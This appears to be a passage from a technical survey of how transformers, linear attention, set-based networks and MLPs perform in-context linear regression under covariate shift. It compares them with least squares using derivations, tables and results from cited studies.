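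$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + mm^\top .$$

This second-moment matrix has the eigenvalue $1 + \lVert m\rVert^2$ along $m$ and 1 in every other direction. With ten coordinates, the largest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 41 under the mild shift and to 161 under the severe one. A linear layer trained on long prompts with standard Gaussian inputs has $A = I$ and predicts

$$\hat y \approx w\cdot x_{\text{query}} + (w \cdot m)(m\cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

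The second term is the error. Under the mild shift, $m \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ is typically about 40. Bordelon and colleagues derive an error formula for a changed covariance, which also applies to this second-moment matrix. The formula gives the values in the table for standard Gaussian task vectors and long prompts with exact labels.

| Mean of each coordinate | Largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ | Mean squared label | Normalised error, linear layer | Normalised error, OLS |
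|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 50 | 1,312 | 0 |
| 4 | 161 | 170 | about 24,200 | 0 |

Even the "mild" shift therefore harms a single linear layer far more than the rotations and rescalings considered earlier. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz did not test linear attention, but a transformer that applied one fixed matrix could not have been usefully robust at a mean of 2. Their transformers partly succeeded, which suggests that they were doing something more adaptive.

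### Why the set-based network might fail

The shifted inputs lie almost entirely outside the region that training covers. The average squared length of an input rises from 10 to 50 under the mild shift, and only about one standard Gaussian input in four million is at least that long. Averaging makes the mismatch worse for ρ. In a training prompt of 20 examples, the mean of each input coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a mean of 2 is about nine standard deviations away in each of the ten coordinates.

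The second-moment matrix changes just as much. With 20 training examples, the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Lambda$ is usually below 3, so the network has no training data on inverting a matrix with an eigenvalue of 41. As a one-dimensional example, suppose a ReLU network has learned $1/s$ accurately for $s$ up to 3 and then continues along the tangent. At $s = 41$ it outputs about −3.9, while the right value is 0.024. Real networks need not extrapolate exactly this way, but the training loss does not correct them when they do.

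A network can correct for a shifted input mean without inverting a matrix. If it subtracts the product of the mean label and the mean input from the average of $y_i x_i$, the result on a long prompt is close to $w$, because the variation around the mean still has identity covariance. A set-based network could learn this correction from the averages of $x_i$, $y_i$ and $y_i x_i$. During training, however, the means are zero apart from sampling fluctuations, so learning it would help little. The set-based networks may have trouble with a new mean only because they never trained on one, so that trouble is weak evidence about how well they would handle the harder problem of inverting a rotated covariance.

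One could instead make the architecture insensitive to the inputs' mean. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* includes a transformer that receives no absolute input positions, so shifting all the inputs by the same amount does not change its predictions. In linear regression, this would only turn the covariate shift into a task shift. The labels of inputs with mean $m$ contain the constant $w \cdot m$, which a model that ignores the inputs' position has to treat as an unexplained offset. Under the mild shift, this offset has a standard deviation of about 6.3, twice that of the labels in training.

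### Larger task vectors

The linear layer's normalised error does not change when the task vector grows, a compensating strength that set-based networks lack. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained a set-based network on functions $f(x) = a + bx$, with $a$, $b$ and $x$ all uniform between −1 and 1. Both ψ and ρ were four-layer MLPs of width 256. At test time they drew $a$ and $b$ from a range σ times as wide and kept the input distribution the same. Dividing their errors by the mean squared label, $4\sigma^2/9$, gives the approximate normalised errors below, with a 12-layer transformer for comparison.

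| Range of coefficients, σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based network | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Transformer | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The models rank in the same order as in Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's experiment. The transformer is more accurate on familiar prompts and degrades more slowly, but neither model keeps its error at zero, as OLS does. Naim and colleagues included the set-based network because it has no attention and no normalisation layers, two features they suspected of causing the transformer's failure. The set-based network declines similarly, so removing both features is not enough to prevent the failure. They did not test the set-based network on shifted inputs.

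Attention also did better than averaging on familiar test prompts in two studies of related problems. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares Deep Sets with the Set Transformer, which replaces averaging with attention, on regression with several kinds of noise. Deep Sets learned from fewer training tasks but levelled off at a higher error. With about 300 or more training tasks, the Set Transformer was substantially better, though it needed more careful tuning and converged less reliably under heavy-tailed noise. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) compares a transformer with a Deep Sets model of about the same size at estimating the parameters of nonlinear regression models. With one of the training objectives, the transformer had a clearly lower average loss in three of four settings and about the same loss in the fourth.

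A plausible reason is that Deep Sets must compress each example without information about the others or the query, whereas attention can weight an example according to both. OLS does not require this weighting, since in ten dimensions it can be computed from 65 averages over the examples, but a trained network may not learn to compute those averages.

### MLPs without averaging

An even simpler approach is to write the whole prompt as one long vector and give it to an ordinary MLP. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested this with eight-dimensional inputs, eight examples per prompt and slightly noisy labels, so the MLP received 81 numbers. They also tested the MLP-Mixer, which alternates between transforming every column of the prompt matrix with the same weights and mixing information across columns. To compare these models fairly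 with transformers, they counted the total arithmetic operations used in training.

With enough compute, all three architectures came close to the error of the best possible ridge regression. With less compute, the transformers did somewhat better, but the results overlapped considerably. Tong and Pehlevan also restricted training to a fixed pool of task vectors. As the pool grew, every architecture switched from learning the pool itself to learning a method that worked on new task vectors. The transformers switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than the others.

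Unlike the other models, the MLP got worse quickly as prompts grew. With more than 26 examples, it failed to learn in context at all and did about as well as always predicting zero. The Mixer stayed near the optimum even on very long prompts. A plain MLP has separate weights for each position in the prompt, so it has to learn separately how to use the first example and the twentieth. The Mixer shares some of its weights across examples, as set-based networks and transformers do.

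The MLPs' error is near-optimal on short prompts. In this setting, the best single linear attention layer has a normalised error of about 0.54 (leaving out the query's own noise), while the best ridge regression has about 0.2. No fixed matrix can close that gap, so the MLPs must have learned to use each prompt's own covariance, at least over the range that standard Gaussian inputs produce.

It is unknown whether this ability extends beyond that range. Tong and Pehlevan drew the regression inputs from a standard Gaussian in both training and testing, so their result does not show that MLPs match transformers or outperform linear attention under covariate shift.

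The MLPs were more robust than the transformers to changed inputs in tasks of a different kind. In one task, the model receives five points evenly spaced on a circle and must pick the one closest to a query point. After training on a circle of radius 1, the MLP still did well when the radius changed, while the transformer's performance quickly collapsed. In another, the model must find the one point out of six that has been moved away from the rest. The models were trained with a displacement of 5. At larger displacements, the MLP's performance remained perfect while the transformer's declined.

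These results are the opposite of what Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found for set-based networks, but the tasks here allow more error in the output. The model only has to give the right point the highest score, and a score that keeps growing with distance is good enough. In regression the size of the output matters too, so a network that extrapolates in the right direction but at the wrong rate still makes large errors. Even the MLP failed, along with every other model, when the points on the circle always came in clockwise order during training and in random order at test time.

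*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) compares an MLP with transformers on fitting sine and cosine functions and combinations of them. The MLP received 39 input-label pairs and had to predict the label of a 40th input. It had the same limits as the transformers in generalising to new functions. New functions are again a task shift, so this result doesn't show how MLPs handle a new input covariance.

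### What universality guarantees

In *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove that MLPs can in principle do much more than these experiments required. They treat a prompt as a set of examples with their frequencies, so order does not matter. For any continuous function from prompts and queries to predictions, and any compact (and therefore bounded) set of prompts, some ReLU MLP approximates the function as closely as desired on all but a small fraction of the prompts. Furuya and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for transformers in 2024. Kratsios and Furuya conclude that the transformer's practical advantage must come from something other than universality, such as its inductive bias (the kinds of solution training tends to find) or more stable training.

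OLS is continuous as long as the inputs stay away from linear dependence. A single MLP can therefore approximate OLS on a bounded set containing nearly all the prompts with means of 0, 2 and 4, excluding those whose inputs are close to linear dependence. The existence of this MLP does not imply that training will find it, especially if all the training prompts have mean 0.

The proof's construction also has little in common with regression. It divides the set of prompts into small cells and, much like a lookup table, gives the network a constant output on almost all of each cell. The bound on units per layer contains the factor $N^{2C}$, where $N$ is the number of distinct examples and $C$ is the total number including repeats. For 20 different examples this is $20^{40}$, or about $10^{52}$. A practical network would need a method that uses far fewer units, such as OLS itself. A lookup table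 can agree with OLS on every prompt in its cells, but nothing constrains its outputs outside them.

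## Do full transformers fail in the same way?

Full transformers handle many covariate shifts that would make the single linear layer fail, but their errors also grow when the scale of the inputs is very different from training. Most of the evidence comes from small models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The standard version has 12 layers, each with eight softmax attention heads, an MLP, and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. These results are early, since nearly all the experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and the models have about ten million parameters.

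### Inputs with a different shape

Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on 20-dimensional inputs with identity covariance, then changed the distribution of the test inputs in several ways. In most of these tests they kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training, which separates the effect of shape from the effect of scale.

In one test, all the inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace. They need a variance of 2 in each direction of the subspace to keep the same average length as the training inputs. A linear layer trained on long prompts has $A = I$ here, so it would double every coefficient and do no better than predicting zero.

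In another test, the examples in each prompt all came from one orthant, so each coordinate had the same sign in every example. The query could have any signs. This restriction gives the example inputs a large mean. Their second-moment matrix has an eigenvalue of 13.1 along the mean and 0.36 in every other direction, which works out to a normalised error of 7.7 for the linear layer.

| Test inputs | Linear layer, long prompts | Transformer, 20 examples | Transformer, 40 examples |
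|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace | 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 |
| Examples from one orthant | 7.7 | 0.062 | 0.004 |

The transformer must therefore be using the prompt's own input covariance in some way, rather than applying one fixed matrix to the average of $y_i x_i$. Garg and colleagues conclude from the subspace test that the model has a valid procedure for orthogonalising linearly dependent inputs. That seems too specific, because repeated gradient steps from zero would also fit such inputs without orthogonalising them.

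The skewed covariance, with κ = 400, was harder. The transformer matched OLS up to ten examples, but then its error levelled off while OLS's kept falling. The transformer still had less than half the error of a nearest-neighbour predictor in most cases. The linear layer's normalised error would be about 84, nearly all of it from the strongest direction, where the variance is 12.5 instead of 1.

Garg and colleagues also trained versions with 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters, on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions. Larger models usually had considerably lower errors on skewed inputs and on single orthants, even where their errors on familiar inputs were only slightly lower. But errors showed no clear trend with model size when the inputs changed scale.

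### Inputs on a different scale

Garg and colleagues tested scale by multiplying all the inputs by a constant $c$. They report squared error divided by $d$. Always predicting zero scores $c^2$ on this measure, so the second row of the table divides their figures by $c^2$ to give the normalised error. All the figures are for 40 examples, and the linear layer was also trained on prompts of that length.

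| Input scale $c$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error divided by $d$ | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Transformer, normalised error | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Linear layer, normalised error | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 6.2 | 42 |

(If Garg and colleagues had already divided by $c^2$ in this test, which they do not mention doing, the first row would be the normalised error.)

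The transformer and the linear layer seem to fail differently on scaled inputs, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as having the same failure mode. Tripling the inputs makes the transformer's normalised error about a hundred times larger, but still far below the error from predicting zero. The linear layer's error is 42 times the error from predicting zero. The order reverses with small inputs, where the linear layer never does worse than predicting zero but the transformer appears to at $c = 1/3$. The two models are alike in that both make errors at scales where OLS would have made none.

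The transformer is also slightly less robust than the linear layer to other shifts. When Garg and colleagues scaled the task vector instead of the inputs, by the same factors, the transformer's normalised error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.011, whereas the linear layer's would not have changed. Scaling only the query made little difference up to a factor of 2, but the error then slowly increased.

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, ran a similar test on a different kind of task. They drew each prompt's task vector from a fixed list, with 5 or 20 vectors in the main experiments, and trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional inputs. The transformer still worked to some extent when they multiplied the inputs by 0.33, 0.5 or 2, but it failed when they multiplied them by 3. This agrees with Garg and colleagues' result on large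 inputs, which is some evidence that the problem does not depend on the exact distribution of task vectors.

### What varied training covariances add

A single linear layer gains from varied training covariances, but it can only learn a compromise between them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a transformer can do better. They trained GPT-2 models with $d = 20$ on prompts of up to 40, 70 or 100 examples. For some models, they used only the identity covariance. For the others, they used a new diagonal covariance in every prompt, with each variance drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. At test time, they drew covariances from the same distribution and multiplied them by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3. Each test used 64 covariances with 64 prompts for each.

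The models trained on the identity covariance succeeded on the unscaled random covariances, where a linear layer with the same training would have a normalised error of 3, but they failed at variance scales of 4 and 9. A variance scale of 4 doubles the input scale. Garg and colleagues found a better result at that doubling, but the inputs here are uneven as well as large. The largest of 20 exponential variances averages about 3.6, so at a variance scale of 4 a typical prompt has a direction with a variance of about 14.

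Training on random covariances improved the results on high-variance prompts, though the models still did worse than OLS at a scale of 9. For comparison, a linear layer trained on long prompts with the same random covariances has normalised errors of 0.33, 6.3 and 43 at the three scales.

The plots also show that error spikes when a test prompt is longer than the training prompts. The likely cause is GPT-2's positional encodings, which are vectors that mark each token's place in the prompt. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the training length. The spike appears with and without a covariate shift, so only results within the training length can be used to judge the shift's effect.

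The choice of training covariances may explain why large scales remained difficult. Individual variances differ greatly from prompt to prompt, but their average over 20 directions is rarely far from 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.22. An average of 4 is so unlikely that it would almost certainly not appear in 32 million training prompts. The training data varied the shape of the covariance much more than its overall size, so learning to correct for size would have done little to reduce the training loss. Multiplying each training prompt's inputs by a random constant would be a simple test of this explanation.

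Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tried a wider range of test shapes. Their transformers predicted both the label and its uncertainty, with $d = 8$. One model trained on identity covariance, and another on diagonal covariances with variances drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The four test settings were:

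- a variance of 4 in every direction;
- variances of $8/i$, which fall from 8 to 1;
- variances of $8/i^2$, which fall from 8 to 0.125;
- variances of $8/i$ along axes rotated at random for each prompt.

The model with varied training had lower errors for both the label and the uncertainty in all four settings. This held even in the last setting, which had rotated axes, although the training covariances were always diagonal.

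This improvement is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. For a single linear layer with long prompts and exact labels, the same change of training data lowers the normalised error from 9 to 2.8 in the first setting, and by a factor of about 2.6 in each of the others. The layer achieves this by learning a smaller fixed matrix, $A = \frac23 I$ instead of $I$. Error can therefore fall after varied training even if the model doesn't adapt. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with OLS is the better test because it better shows how close the model comes to the best possible error.

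Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) made a narrower comparison in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*. They use "concept shift" to mean a change in the rule between a prompt's examples and its query. They trained eight-layer transformers on noisy 32-dimensional problems whose inputs had either equal variance in all directions or ten times as much variance in half the directions as in the other half. They then tested both kinds of model on the unequal-variance inputs, shrinking the query's coefficients in the high-variance directions by varying amounts.

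The transformer trained on unequal variances closely followed an optimally tuned ridge regression with a different penalty for each group of directions. This is equivalent to first rescaling the inputs so that all directions have the same variance. The transformer trained on equal variances adapted poorly. As the number of examples grew, its error rose to a peak before falling, and the peak was much higher than theory predicts for ridge regression with a single penalty. The gap widened as the concept shift became stronger. So even a model that uses the prompt's covariance seems to depend partly on the input variances in its training data.

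*Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, another early paper, also reports that transformers generalised better when trained on distributions with larger variance. But none of them learned the rule $f(x) = ax + b$ robustly, with or without label noise.

### Do transformers learn least squares?

Because trained transformers match OLS closely on familiar prompts, several early papers suggested that they implement OLS or something like it. Unlike the single linear layer, a full transformer is expressive enough to do this in principle. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and least squares to any desired precision. On standard noisy regression problems, they can reach the best possible rate of error, $d\sigma^2/N$, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically.

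*Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) proves that one linear layer with specific parameters reproduces the OLS estimator. The construction is highly sensitive to changes in the data distribution, so it is consistent with the earlier result that no fixed weights compute OLS on every prompt. The paper suggests that nonlinear activations, softmax, multiple heads and stacked layers reduce this sensitivity in modern transformers. GPT-2 has all of these, so the experiments above cannot show which of them helps.

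Some of the evidence that the transformer behaves like OLS comes from prompts unlike those in training. The subspace and orthant tests are the clearest cases. Garg and colleagues also added noise to the test labels after training on exact ones. With noisy labels, the error of OLS peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because OLS fits the noise there. This pattern is called double descent, and the transformer's error had a similar peak. A model that had learned a strongly regularised method would have avoided it.

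The main evidence that the transformer isn't running OLS is its sensitivity to scale, which OLS does not share. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) makes the same argument about its one-dimensional tasks, where linear regression on exact data would have recovered $a$ and $b$ exactly. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reject the OLS explanation outright in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. Even on familiar problems, the transformer's error stops falling at about $10^{-5}$, as Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*.

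These failures rule out exact OLS on all inputs, but not an approximate solver that works over a limited range, and most of the rival proposals are of this kind. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares the layers of a transformer to the steps of an iterative method. It trains a separate readout for each layer to turn that layer's internal state into a prediction. "Second-order" refers to methods such as Newton's, which converge much faster than gradient descent. Because the training and test prompts come from the same distribution, the comparison describes how the error falls from layer to layer only on prompts like those used in training.

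Garg and colleagues' scaling results are evidence against one simple account of what the transformer computes, a fixed series of plain gradient steps. Twelve steps of size 0.5 multiply the error along a direction with variance $h$ by $(1 - 0.5h)^{12}$. This is about 0.0002 for $h = 1$, but about 3.4 million for $h = 9$, the variance after tripling the inputs. The transformer's normalised error at that scale was 0.06, so something in the network keeps the updates from diverging. Softmax attention and layer normalisation are both plausible causes.

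A network can also learn a closed-form solution under the right conditions. Hagiwara constructs a transformer with masked linear attention that computes the exact least-squares formula for regression on a single input variable. In a numerical example, a trained network used this construction. But that network was trained to predict the least-squares estimate itself, and a penalty on the size of the weights encouraged a sparse solution. Neither condition holds in the GPT-2 experiments, where the network learns from labels alone.

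### Why close agreement with OLS is weak evidence

A short identity explains why agreement on familiar prompts says so little about the algorithm. Let $y^*$ be the best possible prediction given the prompt, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{prompt}]$. For any model's prediction $\hat y$,

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y - y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\hat y - y^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(y^* - y)^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so a model whose error is close to the minimum must make nearly the same predictions as $y^*$ on average, however it computes them. With exact labels and standard Gaussian task vectors, $y^*$ is the minimum-length OLS prediction. Close agreement with OLS on the training distribution therefore shows only that training went well.

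Pathak and colleagues' results illustrate the point with a different optimum. When task vectors come from a known list $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of the task vector is the posterior mean

$$\hat w = \sum_{j=1}^m p_j w_j, \qquad p_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (w_j \cdot x_i - y_i)^2\right).$$

The transformer beat OLS on these tasks. Of all the methods that Pathak and colleagues compared, the posterior mean with the true list gave the predictions closest to the transformer's. This posterior mean is a weighted average of the vectors in the list that favours those that fit the examples best. So the same architecture resembles OLS or a quite different method, depending on its training.

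The identity makes this less surprising, because the distance to the posterior mean equals the transformer's excess error. The scaling test again provides the independent evidence. The formula for $p_j$ conditions on the inputs, so it is optimal for any input distribution. A transformer that computed it correctly for all inputs would have performed as well at a scaling factor of 3 as at a factor of 1.

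Liu, Cai and colleagues draw a similar distinction by testing how transformers estimate uncertainty. On familiar prompts, the transformers' estimates of the label noise were close to those of the best Bayesian predictor. The researchers then changed the typical noise level from about 1 to 0.5, 2 or 4. The Bayesian predictor started from the wrong assumption but corrected it as examples accumulated. When the shift was large, the transformers deviated from the Bayesian predictor, and a model trained on 4,096 tasks deviated more than one trained on 65,536. Under the largest shift, the model trained on fewer tasks tended to treat the new data as if they came from the training distribution.

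In another of their experiments, models from different points in a single training run performed equally well on familiar prompts but differently on unfamiliar ones. During training, they paired task vectors that had positive coordinates with certain ranges of label noise, and those that had negative coordinates with other ranges. They then tested the model on prompts that swapped the pairing. After 20,000 training steps, the model assigned the noise to the correct group of ranges in about 80% of the swapped prompts. With further training, its accuracy on these prompts kept falling, while its accuracy on the original pairing stayed the same. Most of its mistakes followed the pairing from training, which suggests that it had come to rely on that pairing instead of on the examples.

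Liu, Cai and colleagues call such learned regularities statistical shortcuts, including the training covariance stored in a linear layer's weights. Such a shortcut lowers the training loss or leaves it unchanged, so the training loss does not show that the model has learned one.

Deliberately chosen prompts are a more demanding test than random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) alters the inputs in a prompt to push a model's prediction towards a chosen wrong value. If transformers implemented OLS, an alteration that misleads OLS should mislead them in the same way, and vice versa. Alterations designed against OLS had similar effects on some of the transformers. Alterations designed against the transformers made their predictions differ much more from those of OLS, and the difference grew as the target value became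 less typical of the training data. The transformers therefore seem to share some weaknesses with OLS and to have others that OLS lacks.

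## Does softmax attention restore robustness?

Adding a softmax to the single linear layer does not fix its failures under covariate shift, even though the full transformers in the previous section use softmax attention and handled several of these shifts. On long prompts with Gaussian inputs, a softmax layer makes the same predictions as a linear one, including the wrong predictions after a change of covariance.

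### One softmax head on a long prompt

As before, let $U$ be the matrix that produces the attention scores and $v$ the number that multiplies the labels. An attention head is one such set of weights. With a single head, the prediction is

$$\hat y = v\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i^\top U x_{\text{query}}}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top U x_{\text{query}}}} .$$

Since $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, this equals $v\,w$ times a weighted average of the inputs. As the prompt grows, that average approaches the mean of a new distribution, which we get by multiplying the density of the inputs by $e^{x^\top U x_{\text{query}}}$. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Λ′, completing the square gives

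$$e^{-\frac12 x^\top \Lambda'^{-1} x \,+\, x^\top U x_{\text{query}}} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (x-m)^\top \Lambda'^{-1} (x-m)}, \qquad m = \Lambda' U x_{\text{query}} .$$

The weighting leaves the covariance as it was and moves the mean from zero to $m$. With $A = vU$, the prediction therefore approaches

$$\hat y \to w \cdot \Lambda' A\, x_{\text{query}} ,$$

which is also the long-prompt prediction of linear attention.

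With $v = 1$ and the earlier example's training variances of 4 and 1, $A$ is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 1. For the query $(1, 1)$, the weighting moves the mean of the training inputs to $(1, 1)$, the query itself, and the averaged label is correct. If the test inputs have variances 1 and 4, the weighting moves the mean to $(0.25, 4)$. With $w = (1, 3)$, the head then predicts 12.25 instead of the correct 4, the same wrong answer as the linear layer.

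This assumes that training fits $A$ to the old covariance. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) proves that it can when the labels are exact, the training prompts share a single invertible covariance, and the starting weights have the same form as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. If the training prompts are long enough, gradient flow brings the softmax layer's error arbitrarily close to zero, though the theorem does not give the required length. In the limit of infinitely long prompts, $U$ is proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and $vU$ equals $\Lambda^{-1}$. The paper does not measure the effect of a shift at test time, but that effect follows from the formula above.

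*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) extends the long-prompt formula beyond independent Gaussian inputs. The inputs may depend on one another, as long as their long-run averages converge, and their distribution may be any linear transformation of a rotationally symmetric one. The output then approaches $w \cdot \Lambda' U x_{\text{query}}$ times a positive number, which can vary with the query and the covariance. A single number cannot correct two directions that need different corrections, so the layer is not robust for non-Gaussian inputs of this kind either.

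Xu and Fang fixed the weights by hand, so their result shows what an attention head can compute, not what training would produce. But their simulation is still the closest thing to a direct test, because every prompt had a new covariance as well as a new task. The head's output approached one plain gradient step within a few hundred examples. The prompt's covariance therefore remained as a factor in the prediction, whereas OLS would have cancelled it.

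### How many examples the average needs

The equivalence can require very long prompts. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the scores across the examples. A head with widely spread scores puts most of its weight on a few examples, and its weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of $M/e^{s^2}$ examples. A larger $v$ allows a smaller $U$ for the same $A$, which brings the scores closer together, but it also magnifies random variation in the average label. In the table, $d = 20$, Λ′ = Λ = I and $A = I$, so the head in every row gives the right answer on an infinitely long prompt. The last column is the approximate number of examples needed to reduce the normalised error to 0.1 for a typical query.

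| Layer | Variance of the scores | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $v = 1$ | 20 | 10 billion |
| Softmax, $v = 2.1$ (Boursier and Boyer's limit) | 4.5 | 4,800 |
| Softmax, $v = 4.5$ (the best choice, $\sqrt d$) | 1 | 570 |
| Linear attention | not applicable | 210 |

Even with the best split between $v$ and $U$, one softmax head needs almost three times as many examples as linear attention. Linear attention also had the lower error throughout Boursier and Boyer's five-dimensional experiments, and the gap narrowed as prompts grew. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound on the distance from the long-prompt limit. The bound is guaranteed only above a minimum prompt length, which grows exponentially with the square of the attention weights' scale.

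### Two heads, and inputs with a new mean

A second head removes most of this disadvantage. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained softmax layers from random starting weights with $d = 5$, $N = 40$ and slightly noisy labels. A single head learned $U \approx 0.52\,I$ and $v \approx 1.42$. With two heads, one learned $U \approx 0.13\,I$ and $v \approx 3.5$, and the other learned the same values with negative signs. Write $\gamma$ for the 0.13. The scores are now small enough for the approximation $e^z \approx 1 + z$, and the difference between the two softmax averages becomes

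$$\hat y \approx \frac{2 v \gamma}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_{\text{query}} ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the prompt's inputs. This is one gradient step on centred inputs, with step size $2v\gamma$. The learned step size was 0.887, and He and colleagues' theory gives 0.879 as the best value. Layers with three or four heads learned nearly the same predictor.

The exponential function matters little. He et al. replaced it with several other functions, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$, and kept the division by the sum. The step sizes were between 0.88 and 1.01, and the errors again matched those of a gradient step.

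He and colleagues also trained two heads on correlated inputs, where the covariance of coordinates $i$ and $j$ was $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The learned $U$ was no longer a multiple of the identity. It was closer to Zhang and colleagues' matrix $A$, which includes a correction for short training prompts, than to $\Lambda^{-1}$. He and colleagues conjecture that $U$ is proportional to $A$ but have no proof. If it is, multi-head softmax attention stores the training covariance in its weights, as linear attention does.

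The centring helps with one kind of covariate shift. Adding a constant vector $m$ to every example changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. It also adds $w \cdot m$ to every label, and therefore $v\,(w \cdot m)$ to each head's output, but these additions cancel because the two values of $v$ sum to zero. When the mean of ten-dimensional inputs moves from 0 to 2 in every coordinate, the linear layer has a normalised error of 1,312 on long prompts, a single softmax head with $v = \sqrt{10}$ has an error of 8, and two opposite heads have zero error. These values come from the long-prompt formula, not from an experiment, but they suggest one reason why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers were partly robust to this shift.

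He and colleagues found another advantage of softmax attention. Their softmax layers kept improving on prompts longer than the training prompts, while their linear layer, which still divided by the training length, got worse beyond 40 examples. This advantage does not apply to the linear layer discussed so far, from Zhang and colleagues, because it divides by the actual number of examples.

### Larger inputs sharpen the attention

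A covariate shift can also take a softmax layer out of the averaging regime. If all the inputs, including the query, grow by a factor $c$, the scores grow by $c^2$. A head whose scores had a standard deviation of 1 in training has a standard deviation of 4 after the inputs double. On a prompt of 40 examples, most of the attention weight then falls on a few of them.

Softmax attention limits the error because its weights sum to 1, so the prediction always lies between $v$ times the smallest label and $v$ times the largest. The labels grow only as fast as the right answer, so the normalised error levels off as $c$ increases. For one head with $d = 20$ and the weights that theory predicts for $N = 40$, it levels off at about 3.5 on prompts of 40 examples. With two heads it levels off at a higher value, because $v$ is larger. The linear layer's error is already 42 at $c = 3$ and keeps growing.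 A softmax can therefore keep the error bounded, as something in Garg and colleagues' transformer evidently did, but an error of 3.5 is still much worse than predicting zero.

Concentrated attention does not fully explain why full transformers fail. Naim and colleagues saw attention become more concentrated when they enlarged the coefficients of the test functions. They then divided the attention scores by a temperature to spread the weights out again, but this did not restore accuracy, either in models that were already trained or in a model trained that way from the start. They tested a task shift, so their result does not show whether flatter attention would help with a new input covariance.

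### Copying the label of a matching example

Sharply concentrated attention can help if it falls on the right example. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one softmax layer can reach zero loss in this way, whatever the eigenvalues of the input covariance. In these experiments, the eigenvalues fell off as $k^{-a}$ for several values of $a$, and the covariance was randomly rotated in every prompt. With such rotations, a single linear layer has an error that training cannot remove.

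The result depends on an idealisation in which Peng and colleagues treat the query as identical to one of the examples. They do this because some example in an infinitely long prompt lies arbitrarily close to the query. The right answer is then that example's label, and the layer can copy it without estimating $w$ or inverting any matrix. The attention weights were nearly uniform at the start of training. As training continued, the query and key vectors grew longer and the matching example's share of the attention approached 1.

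The layer also normalises its inputs before it computes the scores, which the analyses of averaging above do not assume. Without this step, a long vector that points roughly in the query's direction can have a larger inner product with the query than the matching input does. For inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$ and the query $(1, 1)$, the inner products are 2 and 3, so sharp attention would give the most weight to the wrong example. After scaling to equal length, the matching input always scores highest.

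Peng and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each set of eigenvalues, so they did not test transfer between sets. Copying should transfer, because an exact match would still match under new eigenvalues. It is less clear what happens when no example matches exactly.

### From averaging to copying

The same formula produces the two behaviours in different limits. If the weights stay fixed while the prompt grows, the spread of the scores also stays fixed, and the output approaches that of linear attention. If the weights grow fast enough, the attention concentrates on the highest-scoring example.

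*Attention over noisy examples* (2026) shows when the change occurs if none of the examples is an exact match. The weights start to become uneven when the scores have a standard deviation of about 1. A few of the $M$ examples dominate once the standard deviation exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, which is 2.7 for 40 examples and 5.3 for a million. At that threshold, three to six examples share most of the attention in the cases tested, and a single example takes over only when the standard deviation is much larger. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) gives a threshold that also grows as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for fixed Gaussian scores.

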